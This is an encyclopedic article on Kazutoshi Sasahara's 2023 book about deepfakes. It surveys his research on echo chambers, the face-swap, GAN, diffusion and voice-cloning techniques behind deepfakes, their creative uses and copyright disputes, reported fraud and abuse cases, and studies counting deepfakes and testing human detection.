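# Kazutoshi Sasahara's "The Impact of Deepfakes" (ディープフェイクの衝撃, 2023)

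## The book, its author and its reception in Japan

*ディープフェイクの衝撃* (2023), by Kazutoshi Sasahara (笹原和俊), is a 199-page Japanese paperback about deepfakes, which are images, recordings and videos made or altered with artificial intelligence. The title means "The Impact of Deepfakes", and the subtitle translates as "the destruction and creation that AI technology brings". The book is number 1343 in PHP Shinsho, PHP Institute's series of pocket-sized books for general readers. Japan's National Diet Library classes it under information and society and gives its publication date as March 2023, but Sasahara's staff page at the Institute of Science Tokyo, *SASAHARA KAZUTOSHI*, gives February.

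In a one-sentence blurb, the publisher describes two uses of the technology, fabricated videos of politicians giving speeches and attractive illustrations produced endlessly. Both rely on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Kashiwamura (柏村, 2018) had earlier introduced deepfakes to Japanese readers more narrowly, as the video version of fake news, in *「ディープフェイク」の衝撃*, a Dai-ichi Life Research Institute report with almost the same title. Its leading example was a YouTube clip in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump.

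In the summer of 2022 several companies opened image generators to the public, so that anyone could type a description and get a picture back. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Sasahara's book came out about three months later, which left little time to cover ChatGPT. In April 2023 he spoke at the publisher's book forum under the book's title with "ChatGPT and" added at the front. That spring the National Institute of Informatics started a national study group on large language models, and its magazine, in an interview with the institute's director, described ChatGPT as causing "shockwaves in Japan". Boston Consulting Group's *生成AIに起因するインターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術に係る調査の請負* (2025), a study of AI-made falsehoods online commissioned by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, opens with ChatGPT and prompt-driven image generators as the background.

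### Two definitions

Sasahara defines "deepfake" in a broad and a narrow sense (p. 46). In the broad sense, it means any media generated or edited by AI or machine learning, as well as the technology for doing so. In the narrow sense, it means a fake image, recording or video made to deceive by replacing part of a real one, such as a face or voice, so that the result passes for genuine. The legal scholar Ueda (上田) adopts both definitions at the start of *ディープフェイクと刑事法* (*Deepfake and Criminal Law*, 2024), an article in Kanagawa University's law review.

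An AI-generated illustration of a young woman who does not exist, posted as AI art, is a deepfake in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because its maker has not replaced anyone's face and is not trying to fool anyone. A photorealistic picture of an explosion that never happened, generated from scratch to cause a panic, is harder to classify. Most people would readily call it a deepfake, but the narrow definition, read strictly, excludes it because there was no original photograph to alter.

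The choice between the broad and narrow definitions of "deepfake" affects any claim about how common deepfakes are or how much damage they do. A researcher who uses the broad definition will count many harmless pictures, while the narrow one limits the count to deceptive material from the start. The word "creation" in the book's subtitle makes sense only under the broad definition.

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". Ueda traces it to an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum called r/deepfakes and posted pornographic videos in which celebrities' faces replaced those of the actresses. The journalist Samantha Cole was reporting on the practice for *Vice* by January 2018. Ueda states that deepfakes began in pornography, citing pages 17 and 18 of Sasahara's book and the Japanese translation of Nina Schick's *Deepfakes*.

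The narrow definition, which is based on deception, fits political forgeries and fraud better than it fits the abuse that gave the technology its name. People who visited a forum named r/deepfakes presumably knew the videos were fake, so the aim can hardly have been to deceive them, yet the women in the videos were still wronged. Ueda argues that even an obvious fake violates the victim's sexual self-determination.

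The following account of the book's content is based on its catalogue entry, the publisher's blurb and the passages Ueda cites (pages 17–18 and 46). Sasahara's interviews and research papers are good evidence of how he thinks, but they do not establish what he wrote in the book.

### From positrons to fake news

Sasahara was born in 1976 and trained as a physicist, at Chuo University and then Tokyo Metropolitan University. His first papers were about producing positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons, by firing an electron beam at a tungsten crystal. He switched to birdsong for his doctorate at the University of Tokyo, which he finished in 2005. He and Takashi Ikegami simulated how the "grammar" of songs might evolve as birds sing to one another. At the RIKEN Brain Science Institute, he used recordings of Bengalese finches to work out the rules by which one note follows another.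 Much of this work was aimed at understanding the origins of human language. He also co-authored a 2013 paper in *Nature* on how songbirds and human infants learn, step by step, to combine sounds.

Sasahara's work on social media was similar to his earlier work on birds, since in both he looked for structure in long records of communication. He connected the two in a 2015 talk called "Tweet Communication in Birds and Humans". By September 2011 he was presenting an analysis of Twitter activity before and after that year's earthquake and tsunami. He calls his field computational social science, which uses large digital datasets and computer models to study how people behave together.

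Sasahara's interest in fake news began by chance during a year at Indiana University that started in April 2016. In Nagoya University's *Researchers' VOICE No. 20* (2020), he recalled watching Trump win the presidency "out of a storm of fake news". He wondered whether science could explain how a society fragments, and whether technology could slow the spread of falsehoods. His first book for general readers, *フェイクニュースを科学する* ("The Science of Fake News"), followed in December 2018, with an expanded edition in 2021. He joined the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2020 and became a full professor there in April 2024, six months before it merged into the Institute of Science Tokyo. According to *Kazutoshi Sasahara*, his profile in the national researcher database researchmap, he still held that chair in 2026 and had a new government-funded research project running to 2031.

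Deepfakes appear in the titles of Sasahara's talks from October 2021, when his collaborator Dilrukshi Gamage presented a systematic review of their implications for society. The following July, the two presented a study of what people on Reddit and Twitter say about deepfakes. Sasahara therefore came to the book as a researcher of how falsehoods spread and how people discuss them, rather than as a specialist in computer graphics or law.

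In a 2024 interview for Tokyo Tech's *Redesigning the Information Society*, Sasahara pointed out that rumour and propaganda are old, but that social media now spread information fast and at scale, and generative AI now makes convincing fakes easy to produce. Both developments act on people's existing tendency to see what they want to see. He thinks reason and education alone cannot cope with this and that people need technology to support their judgment. In *偽情報の問題の多様な観点* (笹原, 2024), a comment for Keio University's law journal, he also conceded that the research on disinformation was still poorly organised.

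### How an echo chamber forms

Sasahara expressed his view of social media most exactly in a simulation he built with Filippo Menczer, his mentor at Indiana, and four others. In *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked how little it takes for a mixed network to split into like-minded clusters. The *Journal of Computational Social Science* published the paper in 2021.

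The model starts with a set of users who follow one another at random. Each has an opinion, a number between −1 and +1, also drawn at random, and a screen showing the latest messages from the accounts they follow. Every message carries the opinion of the person who first wrote it. The computer then picks one user at a time and runs through these steps:

1. The user sorts the messages on the screen. A message is agreeable if its opinion lies within a distance ε of the user's own, and disagreeable otherwise.
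2. The user's opinion shifts towards the agreeable messages and ignores the rest. If *o* is the present opinion, the new one is *o* + μ × (the average of *m* − *o* over all agreeable messages *m*), where μ is the strength of influence.
3. With probability *p* the user reposts one of the agreeable messages. Otherwise the user posts a new message with their own opinion.
4. With probability *q* the user picks a disagreeable message, unfollows whoever passed it on, and follows someone else instead.

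For example, a user at 0.2, with ε at 0.4 and μ at 0.5, might see messages at 0.4, 0.5 and −0.7. The first two are within ε of the user's position, so they influence it. They are 0.25 above it on average, and half of that is 0.125, so the user moves to 0.325. The message at −0.7 is too far away to change the user's position, but it could lead the user to drop a contact.

With 100 users, 400 links and ε at 0.4, the network typically split into two separate camps, each with nearly uniform opinions. In the paper, "polarization" means any split into distinct groups, even if their opinions are not extreme. The number of groups depends largely on ε. Narrow-minded users (low ε) form several groups, while sufficiently broad-minded users converge on a single opinion.

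The team then switched off each mechanism in turn. With influence alone, the links stayed as they were and opinions sometimes split after a long time. With unfollowing alone, nobody changed their mind, but like-minded users gathered together, and the network could take very long to split into separate groups. With both on, the camps formed far sooner, about ten times faster when both were fairly strong than when either was weak. Sasahara and colleagues also varied how users choose a replacement for a dropped contact. The network ended up in much the same state every time, which suggests that the unfollowing itself is the cause, but it got there more than twice as fast when users were recommended people with similar views.

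To compare the model with real behaviour, they used tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections, in which 18,470 users formed a retweet network with a conservative and a progressive side. They took the reposting rate and the screen length from earlier studies and searched for the best-fitting values of μ and ε. Then they ran the model until its two camps were as separate as the real ones. They measured separation as one minus the ratio of the number of links between the camps to the number expected in a random network of the same density, so a value of 1 means no links cross.

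At that point the share of closed triangles, in which a user gets the same source both directly and through an intermediary, matched the Twitter data. The differences of opinion between pairs of users also had the same two peaks, one for small differences within a camp and one for large differences between camps. The two camps also formed when the team started from part of a real follower network, with 14,818 accounts.

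This is a weaker test than the phrase "consistent with empirical data" might suggest. The match in separation is not evidence, because the researchers stopped the simulation when it reached the observed level. The triangles and the two humps are some evidence, but the team had tuned two parameters to the same dataset. The data are also a single snapshot, so they don't show whether real users drifted apart in the way the model describes. The fitted version could not reproduce the very unequal popularity of real accounts. The simulation shows that mild influence and occasional unfollowing are enough to split a network, but not that they split American Twitter in 2010.

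The gap is even wider for deepfakes, since nothing in the model is true or false. Sasahara and colleagues give reasons why echo chambers might promote falsehoods, mainly that people inside them hear the same claim repeatedly and rarely see a rebuttal. They also cite experiments by Joshua Becker and others in which exchanging information within politically uniform groups made people more accurate. Based on how the model works, they suggest that platforms could recommend fewer friends of friends, offer a "snooze" instead of a full unfollow, and warn users who are about to cut their only link to a type of source.

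### Reception

Ueda's law review article, which began as a paper for a workshop in August 2023, is the only academic work found to cite the book. It cites the book for its definitions and its account of deepfakes' origin in pornography. The article's legal argument, that Japanese criminal law barely protects people whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes, draws on other literature. A single citation is weak evidence of influence, though it shows that a specialist thought the definitions good enough to build on.

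Searches turned up no reviews of the book in newspapers, magazines or journals, and none by readers, though Japanese bookselling sites may well carry some. The closest thing to a review is an August 2023 item in Sasahara's list of media coverage, in which the *Mainichi* newspaper's science reporters recommended four books. One of the four was probably his, since he lists the item, but the entry does not name the titles. The reporters may instead have recommended his 2018 book, which was then available in an expanded edition.

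Sasahara has appeared often in the press and on television, nearly always in coverage of events in the news. Researchmap lists 54 media items, the latest a Nippon TV programme on avoiding deception in January 2026. In the year after the book's publication, the *Yomiuri* newspaper consulted him for a front-page story on generative AI and disinformation, Fuji TV for a programme on Japan's deepfake future, and the *Asahi* for an article on how liars benefit when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake. Reporters also asked him about a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, as in Borneo Bulletin's *Fake video triggers fears of AI spreading misinformation*. Later, in Inquirer Technology's *Japan advances technologies to combat disinformation*, he discussed people who hold a false belief more strongly after being told that a video is fake.

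Journalists were already consulting Sasahara before the book appeared, so the attention he received afterwards should not be read as acclaim for it. In a 2020 Nagoya University interview, he recalled appearing on a television special about fake news and concluding that he was not suited to television. Journalists called him about vaccine rumours in 2021, and in May 2023 he briefed a Ministry of Internal Affairs study group on echo chambers. He received the Docomo Mobile Science Award in October 2024 for his research on fake news.

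## How deepfakes are made and their creative uses

The computer scientist Isao Echizen led a national research project on fake media in which Sasahara was a principal collaborator. Echizen sorts fake faces into five types in *デジタル空間における情報流通の健全性の確保* (越前, 2023), his slides for a government study group. Software can generate a whole face, change a feature such as hair colour, give one person's expressions to another, match a mouth to new speech, or swap one face for another. Most of the methods for making these fakes belong to three families of neural network: autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

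### Autoencoders and the face swap

An autoencoder has an encoder, E, that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, D, that rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original.

The face swapper that a Reddit user published in 2017 had one encoder and two decoders, as *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) explains. Decoder D_A practises only on pictures of person A, and decoder D_B only on pictures of person B. Both work from the same encoder, so that D_A(E(x_A)) ≈ x_A and D_B(E(x_B)) ≈ x_B. Since E has to serve two people, its numbers come to describe what their pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head and the expression. Each decoder holds what is particular to one face. To make the swap, the user puts in a picture of A and rebuilds it with B's decoder:

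D_B(E(x_A))

The output is B's face with A's pose and expression. For a video, the software repeats this frame by frame and blends each new face into the footage. The training data contains no correct swaps, because no photograph exists of B making exactly the face that A made. The method works only because both decoders use the same code.

It also has a practical drawback, since the network needs new training for every pair of people, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. Later methods combine a numerical description of one person's identity with the pose, expression and lighting of another picture. *DFGC 2022* (2022), a report on a contest between makers and detectors of face swaps, notes that these methods work on any face.

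### Generative adversarial networks

The 2017 version of face-swap deepfakes had no adversarial network. Developers added one later to make the results more realistic. In *米国の動向から考えるディープフェイクへの対応* (横田, 2022), published in February 2022, Keisuke Yokota of the Nakasone Peace Institute, a Tokyo think tank, called the generative adversarial network (GAN) the core technology of deepfakes, which is a little too simple for face swaps.

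Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea. They compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. A generator, G, turns random numbers z into a picture. A discriminator, D (no longer a decoder), looks at a picture x and gives the probability that it is real. The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

min_G max_D 𝔼[log D(x)] + 𝔼[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

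𝔼 is an average over real pictures in the first term and over generated pictures in the second. The discriminator learns to raise the total by scoring real pictures near 1 and fakes near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, and learns to lower that term by making pictures that the discriminator scores as real.

Suppose the discriminator D gives every real picture 0.9 and every fake 0.1. The total is then 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until D can do no better than give every picture 0.5, the total falls to −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest total the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator, and that it gets there only when its pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones.

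The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so its guarantee does not extend to real ones. If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it may produce the same few images that fool the discriminator, whatever random numbers it receives. Early in training, the discriminator rejects crude fakes with such high confidence that the generator learns little. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

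### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could match or beat most GANs of the time on a standard set of small images. During training, the computer takes a real picture x_0, with its pixel values scaled to run from −1 to +1, and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ·x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε

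The number ᾱ sets how much of the picture survives. It starts near 1 and falls almost to 0 over 1,000 steps. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number t, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of that estimate, which the formula writes as ε_θ:

L = 𝔼‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

One pixel is enough to show the arithmetic. Take a bright one, x_0 = 0.8, which is about 230 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Let ᾱ = 0.25, a level that Ho and colleagues' schedule reaches a little over a third of the way through, and let ε = −0.4. Then x_t = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054, a middling grey. Rearranging the formula gives the way back:

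x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ)·ε) / √ᾱ

If the network correctly predicts −0.4, this returns 0.8. If it predicts −0.3, the result is about 0.63, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise causes an error of 0.17 in the pixel. At ᾱ = 0.01, the same mistake would shift the pixel by about 1.0, half the distance from black to white. Going from pure noise to a finished picture in one step would therefore produce large errors, so the generator takes many small steps. At each step, it removes part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and predicts again.

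Predicting the noise is mathematically equivalent to predicting the clean picture, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. But in early experiments, Ho and colleagues got worse images when the network predicted the picture directly.

A text prompt steers the process by changing the noise estimate. In training, the network sees captions along with the pictures, but now and then the caption is blank, so it learns to predict both with and without a description. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe how to combine the two predictions, and *GLIDE* (2021) had already applied an earlier version of their method to ordinary sentences. The generator makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

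ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, no prompt) + s·[ε_θ(x_t, prompt) − ε_θ(x_t, no prompt)]

If the network predicts −0.3 for the same pixel without the prompt and −0.4 with it, a guidance scale s of 2 gives a combined estimate of −0.5. The pixel then comes out at about 0.97, brighter than either prediction alone would make it. A higher scale generally gives better-looking pictures but less variety.

All this takes a lot of computation when the network handles every pixel. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reported that training a powerful pixel-based model takes hundreds of GPU days. Its method compresses pictures with an autoencoder and runs the diffusion on the compressed version, with extra layers that let the text influence the image.

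### Voice cloning

Two months before Sasahara's book appeared, Microsoft researchers showed that a computer could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. Their paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), treats speech as a kind of text. An audio compressor divides each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. A language model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people receives these codes and a phonetic transcription of the words to be spoken. It then continues the sequence of codes, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. The model first predicts the first code of each frame, one frame after another, because this code carries the most information, including much of what identifies the speaker. It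 then fills in the other seven codes for each frame, and a decoder turns them all back into sound.

The cloned speech kept the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room. On one of the two test sets, listeners rated its naturalness 0.04 points above real recordings. This suggests that those listeners heard little difference, though the gap is too small to show that the clone was better.

### From March 2023 to late 2026

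All of these methods existed by March 2023. The autoencoder swap was more than five years old, and newer methods could swap arbitrary faces. Consumer apps let people with no technical knowledge do the same, although *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) found that the apps failed when a face was turned or partly hidden. Diffusion was the newest method, and the public had been using it for well under a year.

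Face swapping has since moved towards diffusion as well. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) wrote in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* that diffusion models were still better at stylised pictures than at the photorealistic faces a convincing deepfake needs, but that the gap was closing. A year later, Li and colleagues judged that diffusion methods produced the most realistic faces and the closest likenesses. Some of these methods now process a video as a whole, which keeps the face steady from one frame to the next. Other researchers have built GAN-based swappers small enough to run on phones.

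The length of recording needed to clone a voice has hardly shrunk since 2023, when Microsoft's system used three seconds. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, and *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, both still give three seconds as the minimum. Speed, language coverage and access have changed more. Qwen's system speaks ten languages and produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds, fast enough for conversation, and the team released it under an open licence. In a blind test run by Mistral, native speakers preferred its clones to those of a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, 68.4% of the time. The test compared only synthetic voices, so it does not show how often people mistake either for a human.

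Cloning no longer needs a data centre either. In November 2026 the San Francisco company Zyphra released a model that clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues tested it in 35 languages, using software that scores how alike two voices sound (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). On clean recordings, the clones scored 83.4 out of 100 for similarity to the sample they were cloned from, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored 70.7. On rougher recordings from the internet, the genuine recordings scored slightly higher, at 79.3 to the clones' 77.3.

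A clone cannot really sound more like a person than that person does. It may score higher partly because it can imitate the particular sample, whereas people sound different from one recording to the next. Zyphra's team also used the same scoring software to choose and reward outputs in the last stages of training, which favours the model in the test. The scores are good evidence that cloning on a phone works, but weaker evidence of how a clone sounds to a relative or colleague.

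Video generators are beginning to include voice cloning too. Some models now produce a clip and its soundtrack together from a written description. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) made such a model speak in a chosen voice by adding one small layer, retraining it briefly and supplying a short recording of that voice. In a test with 30 speakers, its largest version matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated voice cloners did. A forger who in 2023 had to assemble picture, words and voice separately can now get them from one system.

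### Creative uses

The publisher's blurb for Sasahara's book mentions only illustration as a creative use. The rest of the uses described here come from other sources and may not appear in the book.

Researchers have studied the creative uses of deepfakes much less than the dangers. Liu and colleagues collected 826 papers on deepfakes and found a definition in 659. Of these, 624 covered deceptive uses and 110 covered honest ones. They sorted these with a language model and manually checked cases where its reasoning and answer disagreed. The counts reflect what academics discuss as "deepfakes" and surely understate harmless work, since a film studio or hospital that generates images has little reason to use that word.

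In film, the technology can alter an actor's face or age and bring back performers who have died, as Shigeo Morishima of Waseda University notes in *生成AIに関するリスク低減技術について* (森島, 2024). Dubbed films could keep the actors' own voices. *X-Voice* (2026) presents a model that makes a cloned voice speak 30 languages without needing a transcript of the voice sample. Museums and schools could animate historical figures. The dead cannot consent to these uses, so the decision is left to their families or estates, if they have any.

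Medicine may have the clearest need for synthetic images. Yokota suggests generating images of rare diseases, which would give doctors and diagnostic software more examples to learn from. Synthetic scans could also spare hospitals from sharing patients' records. However, a generator trained on a handful of cases may only produce variations on them and miss other forms of the disease. Liu and colleagues describe the benefits of deepfakes in general, including medical ones, as "largely theoretical".

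Two projects show how consent can work in practice. One is Digital Twin Label, a service of the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, in which celebrities register for digital doubles. Morishima presents it as part of a plan for advertising in which software reproduces the actor and the product faithfully and generates everything else. He lists cheaper production and adverts that adapt to the viewer as benefits. Registration implies that the celebrities agreed, and it also gave them some protection. According to Echizen's slides, CyberAgent licensed his institute's detection software in 2022 to look for deepfakes of the registered celebrities.

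The other is a research collection that Facebook built for a contest in deepfake detection. The company used footage of 960 paid actors to make more than 100,000 fake videos, which gave researchers a large public set of videos for testing their software. An earlier and widely used collection, FaceForensics++, took its 1,000 source videos from YouTube. Li and colleagues found Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama among the faces, and it is very unlikely that anyone asked their permission.

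Parody is usually made without permission. A 25-year-old man in Osaka Prefecture made the fake video of Prime Minister Kishida that circulated in 2023, and told The Yomiuri Shimbun that he had meant it as satire and wanted to make people laugh. He used recordings of Kishida's speeches to make his own voice sound like the prime minister's, adjusted the mouth in a real news clip to match, and added a "Breaking News" caption. This took about an hour. A 30-second excerpt drew more than 2.3 million views on X. Neither Kishida nor Nippon TV had agreed to the video, and the broadcaster called the use of its logo on screen unforgivable. Yokota counts parody as a form of free expression, but parody presented as a news bulletin depends on viewers recognising it as a joke, which is harder when they see only a short excerpt.

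### Training on artists' work

Illustration is the only creative use that the book's blurb names, and it is also the most disputed, because image generators are trained on pictures that people drew. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows developers, in principle, to train AI on copyrighted works without the owners' consent. It permits uses, such as data analysis, that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

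Rights holders object to this arrangement, as The Yomiuri Shimbun reported in its article on the Kishida video. An illustrator may spend years developing a body of work. A company can then train a model on it without asking or paying, and offer the public a tool that produces similar pictures in seconds. Even if no single output copies a drawing, the illustrator has to compete with the tool for the same commissions.

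Supporters of the article argue that training resembles study more than publication. A diffusion model uses a drawing to learn to estimate noise, and nobody looks at the drawing for pleasure during training. Copyright protects particular expressions but not styles, so human artists may also learn from one another without permission. Having to license millions of pictures one by one would be slow and costly, and would favour companies rich enough to pay.

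Takashi Uchiyama of Aoyama Gakuin University discusses the economics of AI as a creative tool in *道具としてのAIとクリエイティブ産業の拡大* (内山). He expects AI to draw more amateurs into creative work, and some of them to produce excellent work. He accepts that some paid staff will lose their jobs as a result, while professionals will be able to hand tedious tasks to AI. He wants a human to make the final decisions, and he finds public unease about publishing raw AI output understandable. His essay supports using the tools, which is a separate issue from whether their makers should pay for the training material.

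Much of the legal disagreement is about what counts as unreasonable harm. If only copying counts, it matters whether a generator can reproduce pictures from its training set. Goodfellow and colleagues checked for this in 2014 by printing generated images beside the nearest real ones, and saw no sign of memorisation. Their images were tiny, however, so the result doesn't show whether today's far larger models memorise. If lost commissions also count, a generator could harm an illustrator without reproducing a drawing, and the exception might then cover much ordinary training.

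## Recorded cases, counts and experiments on harm

### Recorded cases

The maker of the fake video of Prime Minister Kishida posted the full version, 3 minutes and 43 seconds long, on the video site Niconico in the summer of 2023, months before it became news. The short excerpt went up on X on 2 November and drew its 2.3 million views within a day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Also Targeted by AI Deepfake... Spreading on SNS*. Nippon TV said it would take "appropriate measures" if necessary. The maker, who had also made videos of former prime minister Shinzo Abe, called the Kishida video satire and told The Yomiuri Shimbun that prime ministers get attention quickly because everyone knows them.

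Sasahara told the newspaper that a fake presented as news attracts attention and spreads. He thought video appeals to people more than writing does and so creates a bad impression more directly. He wanted websites and platforms to act first because public education had fallen behind the technology. Some viewers recognised the fake, since they complained about it in their posts. The view count does not show how many of the others believed it or thought less of Kishida afterwards.

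In a fraud that Hong Kong police reported in early 2024, one employee of a finance company transferred $25 million after joining a video call with digital fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, as the British magazine Prospect reported. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam detection company Deeptrace, describes an earlier case in which the loss was about a hundredth as large. In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to fraudsters after a phone call in what he took to be his German boss's voice. Nobody released a recording of the call, so the firm's insurer is the only source for the claim that software produced the voice.

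On 15 October 2025 Tokyo police arrested a 31-year-old company employee from Akita, in northern Japan, over sexual deepfakes. They suspect he trained free image software on pictures of 262 people, including actresses, pop idols and announcers, and made about 20,000 sexual images in a year, roughly 76 for each person. He sold subscriptions at $1 to $100 a month, and police believe he earned about 1.2 million yen, or 60 yen an image. The Star's *Japan grapples with deepfake pornography, with laws yet to catch up* (2025) reported that he had no professional training in computing and learned the method from online articles and videos.

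A year later the comedian and film director Beat Takeshi said on his television programme that he had found about 40 videos impersonating him. J-CAST News reported in November 2026 that some of them show him giving advice on life, and that strangers have thanked him for it. Another guest, Kaori Manabe, had found some of the sayings useful. Takeshi lost control over what people think he has said. The people who thanked him had evidently been deceived, though it is hard to say what they lost.

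Cases like these show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because reporters tend to choose the large, strange and famous ones. A company that loses a small sum to a cloned voice may keep quiet about it, and failed attempts rarely make the news. A single case also cannot show what would have happened without AI, since a well-written email might have fooled the employee in Hong Kong too.

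Sexual abuse may be especially under-reported. In the article The Star carried, Sumire Nagamori of Hiiragi Net, a private group that reports deepfakes to the authorities, said many victims do not know about the images or cannot speak out. Even so, Japanese police received more than 100 reports in 2024 about sexual deepfakes of minors made from school photographs. Most victims were in junior high or high school, and several were in elementary school.

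### Counting deepfake videos

The most widely quoted figures come from two companies, Deeptrace and Security Hero. Deeptrace searched the web in June and July 2019. Security Hero, which Euronews (2023) described as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud, produced the 2023 count. Both companies had a commercial interest in public concern about deepfakes.

| | 2019 | 2023 | Growth |
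|---|---|---|---|
| All deepfake videos found | 14,678 | 95,820 | 6.5 times |
| Pornographic | about 14,090 (96%) | about 93,900 (98%) | 6.7 times |
| Other | about 590 (4%) | about 1,900 (2%) | 3.3 times |

The number of non-pornographic deepfake videos more than tripled, but their share halved because the number of pornographic ones grew even faster. A reader who sees only the percentages could easily conclude that the number of non-pornographic videos was falling.

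The small numbers in the bottom row are sensitive to rounding. Ajder and colleagues counted 13,254 videos on dedicated pornographic sites and 802 on mainstream ones, which leaves 622 others, not 590. For 2023, a pornographic share that rounds to 98% could leave about 1,400 to 2,400 others. Their number therefore grew between twofold and fourfold. Few of these videos were political. In 2019, politicians made up 12% of the people shown on the 14 largest deepfake channels on YouTube, and entertainers 81%.

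FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, compared the Deeptrace and Security Hero reports and judged their methods similar. Security Hero examined more than 100 websites and 85 channels. If Deeptrace searched less widely, some of the increase between the reports comes from looking in more places.

A more serious problem is that the 96% and 98% are shares only of the deepfakes that people openly present as such. Deeptrace's staff searched Google for phrases such as "deepfake porn portal", followed links from forums, and searched mainstream pornographic sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube they counted only channels devoted mainly to deepfakes. Someone who wants to deceive the public does not label a video "deepfake" or post it on such a channel. Neither count would likely include the cases described above, since the Hong Kong call was never posted, the Akita suspect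 made still images, and the Kishida video was presented as breaking news.

The method also affects what the counts show about victims. On the five pornographic sites that Deeptrace analysed in detail, every person it identified was a woman, and Henry Ajder told IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his team had found no pornographic deepfakes of men. Security Hero put the share of women at 99%. Deeptrace also reported that 99% of the victims worked in entertainment, but this figure is much less reliable because it looked up their names in Wikidata, a database of well-known people that would not list a schoolgirl or an office worker.

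An academic count supports the rough scale of the growth. According to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), one site held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos in November 2023, nearly three times as many as Deeptrace had found on the whole web four years earlier. The videos depicted 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views.

More recent counts cover incidents rather than videos. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, recorded 809 incidents in the first three quarters of 2026, up 24% on the same period of 2025. The increase shrank from 47% in the first quarter to 3% in the third. Surfshark's database has more than three times as many incidents from the United States as from India, which ranks second, and Japan is not in the top eight. These rankings may partly reflect where the press covers deepfakes most.

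The broadest estimate comes from the image-forensics expert Hany Farid, who says half of widely viewed internet content is fake, as reported in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). "Fake" covers far more than deepfakes, and the figure does not separate harmful material from harmless.

### Can people spot a fake?

Even before the current generators existed, people were only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-generated faces. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed 280 people 20 pictures each, drawn at random from 50 photographs and 50 faces made by the generative adversarial network StyleGAN2. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 30% to 85%, so some pictures misled most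 people who saw them. Participants were very confident in their answers, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

Three of the four groups in that experiment received help. One saw 20 labelled fakes beforehand. The other two received a list of ten tell-tale flaws, and one of these also got reminders during the test. None of the three did significantly better than the group without help.

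Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested how well 524 people could spot fake faces made by three generative adversarial networks (GANs), the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Accuracy depended heavily on which generator had made the face, and faces from newer generators were not necessarily more convincing. The researchers also inspected 100 faces from each generator and found unnaturally smooth skin in more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces but in none of the GAN faces.

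Training worked better in this study than it had in 2022. It improved accuracy in most conditions, generally more when it covered a specific generator's flaws. The 342 people who returned five months later had not become significantly worse. Guo and colleagues had first catalogued each generator's flaws systematically, which may explain why their training helped when a general list had not. But training on one generator's flaws is useful only until its developers fix them.

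How well people detect fake video depends on the kind of fake. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips, half of them real, and got 75.3% right. They noticed changes of visual style easily but found small alterations within a real scene harder to spot. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of the deepfakes and recognised 79% of the real videos. They felt equally confident about both, as in the 2022 experiment with faces.

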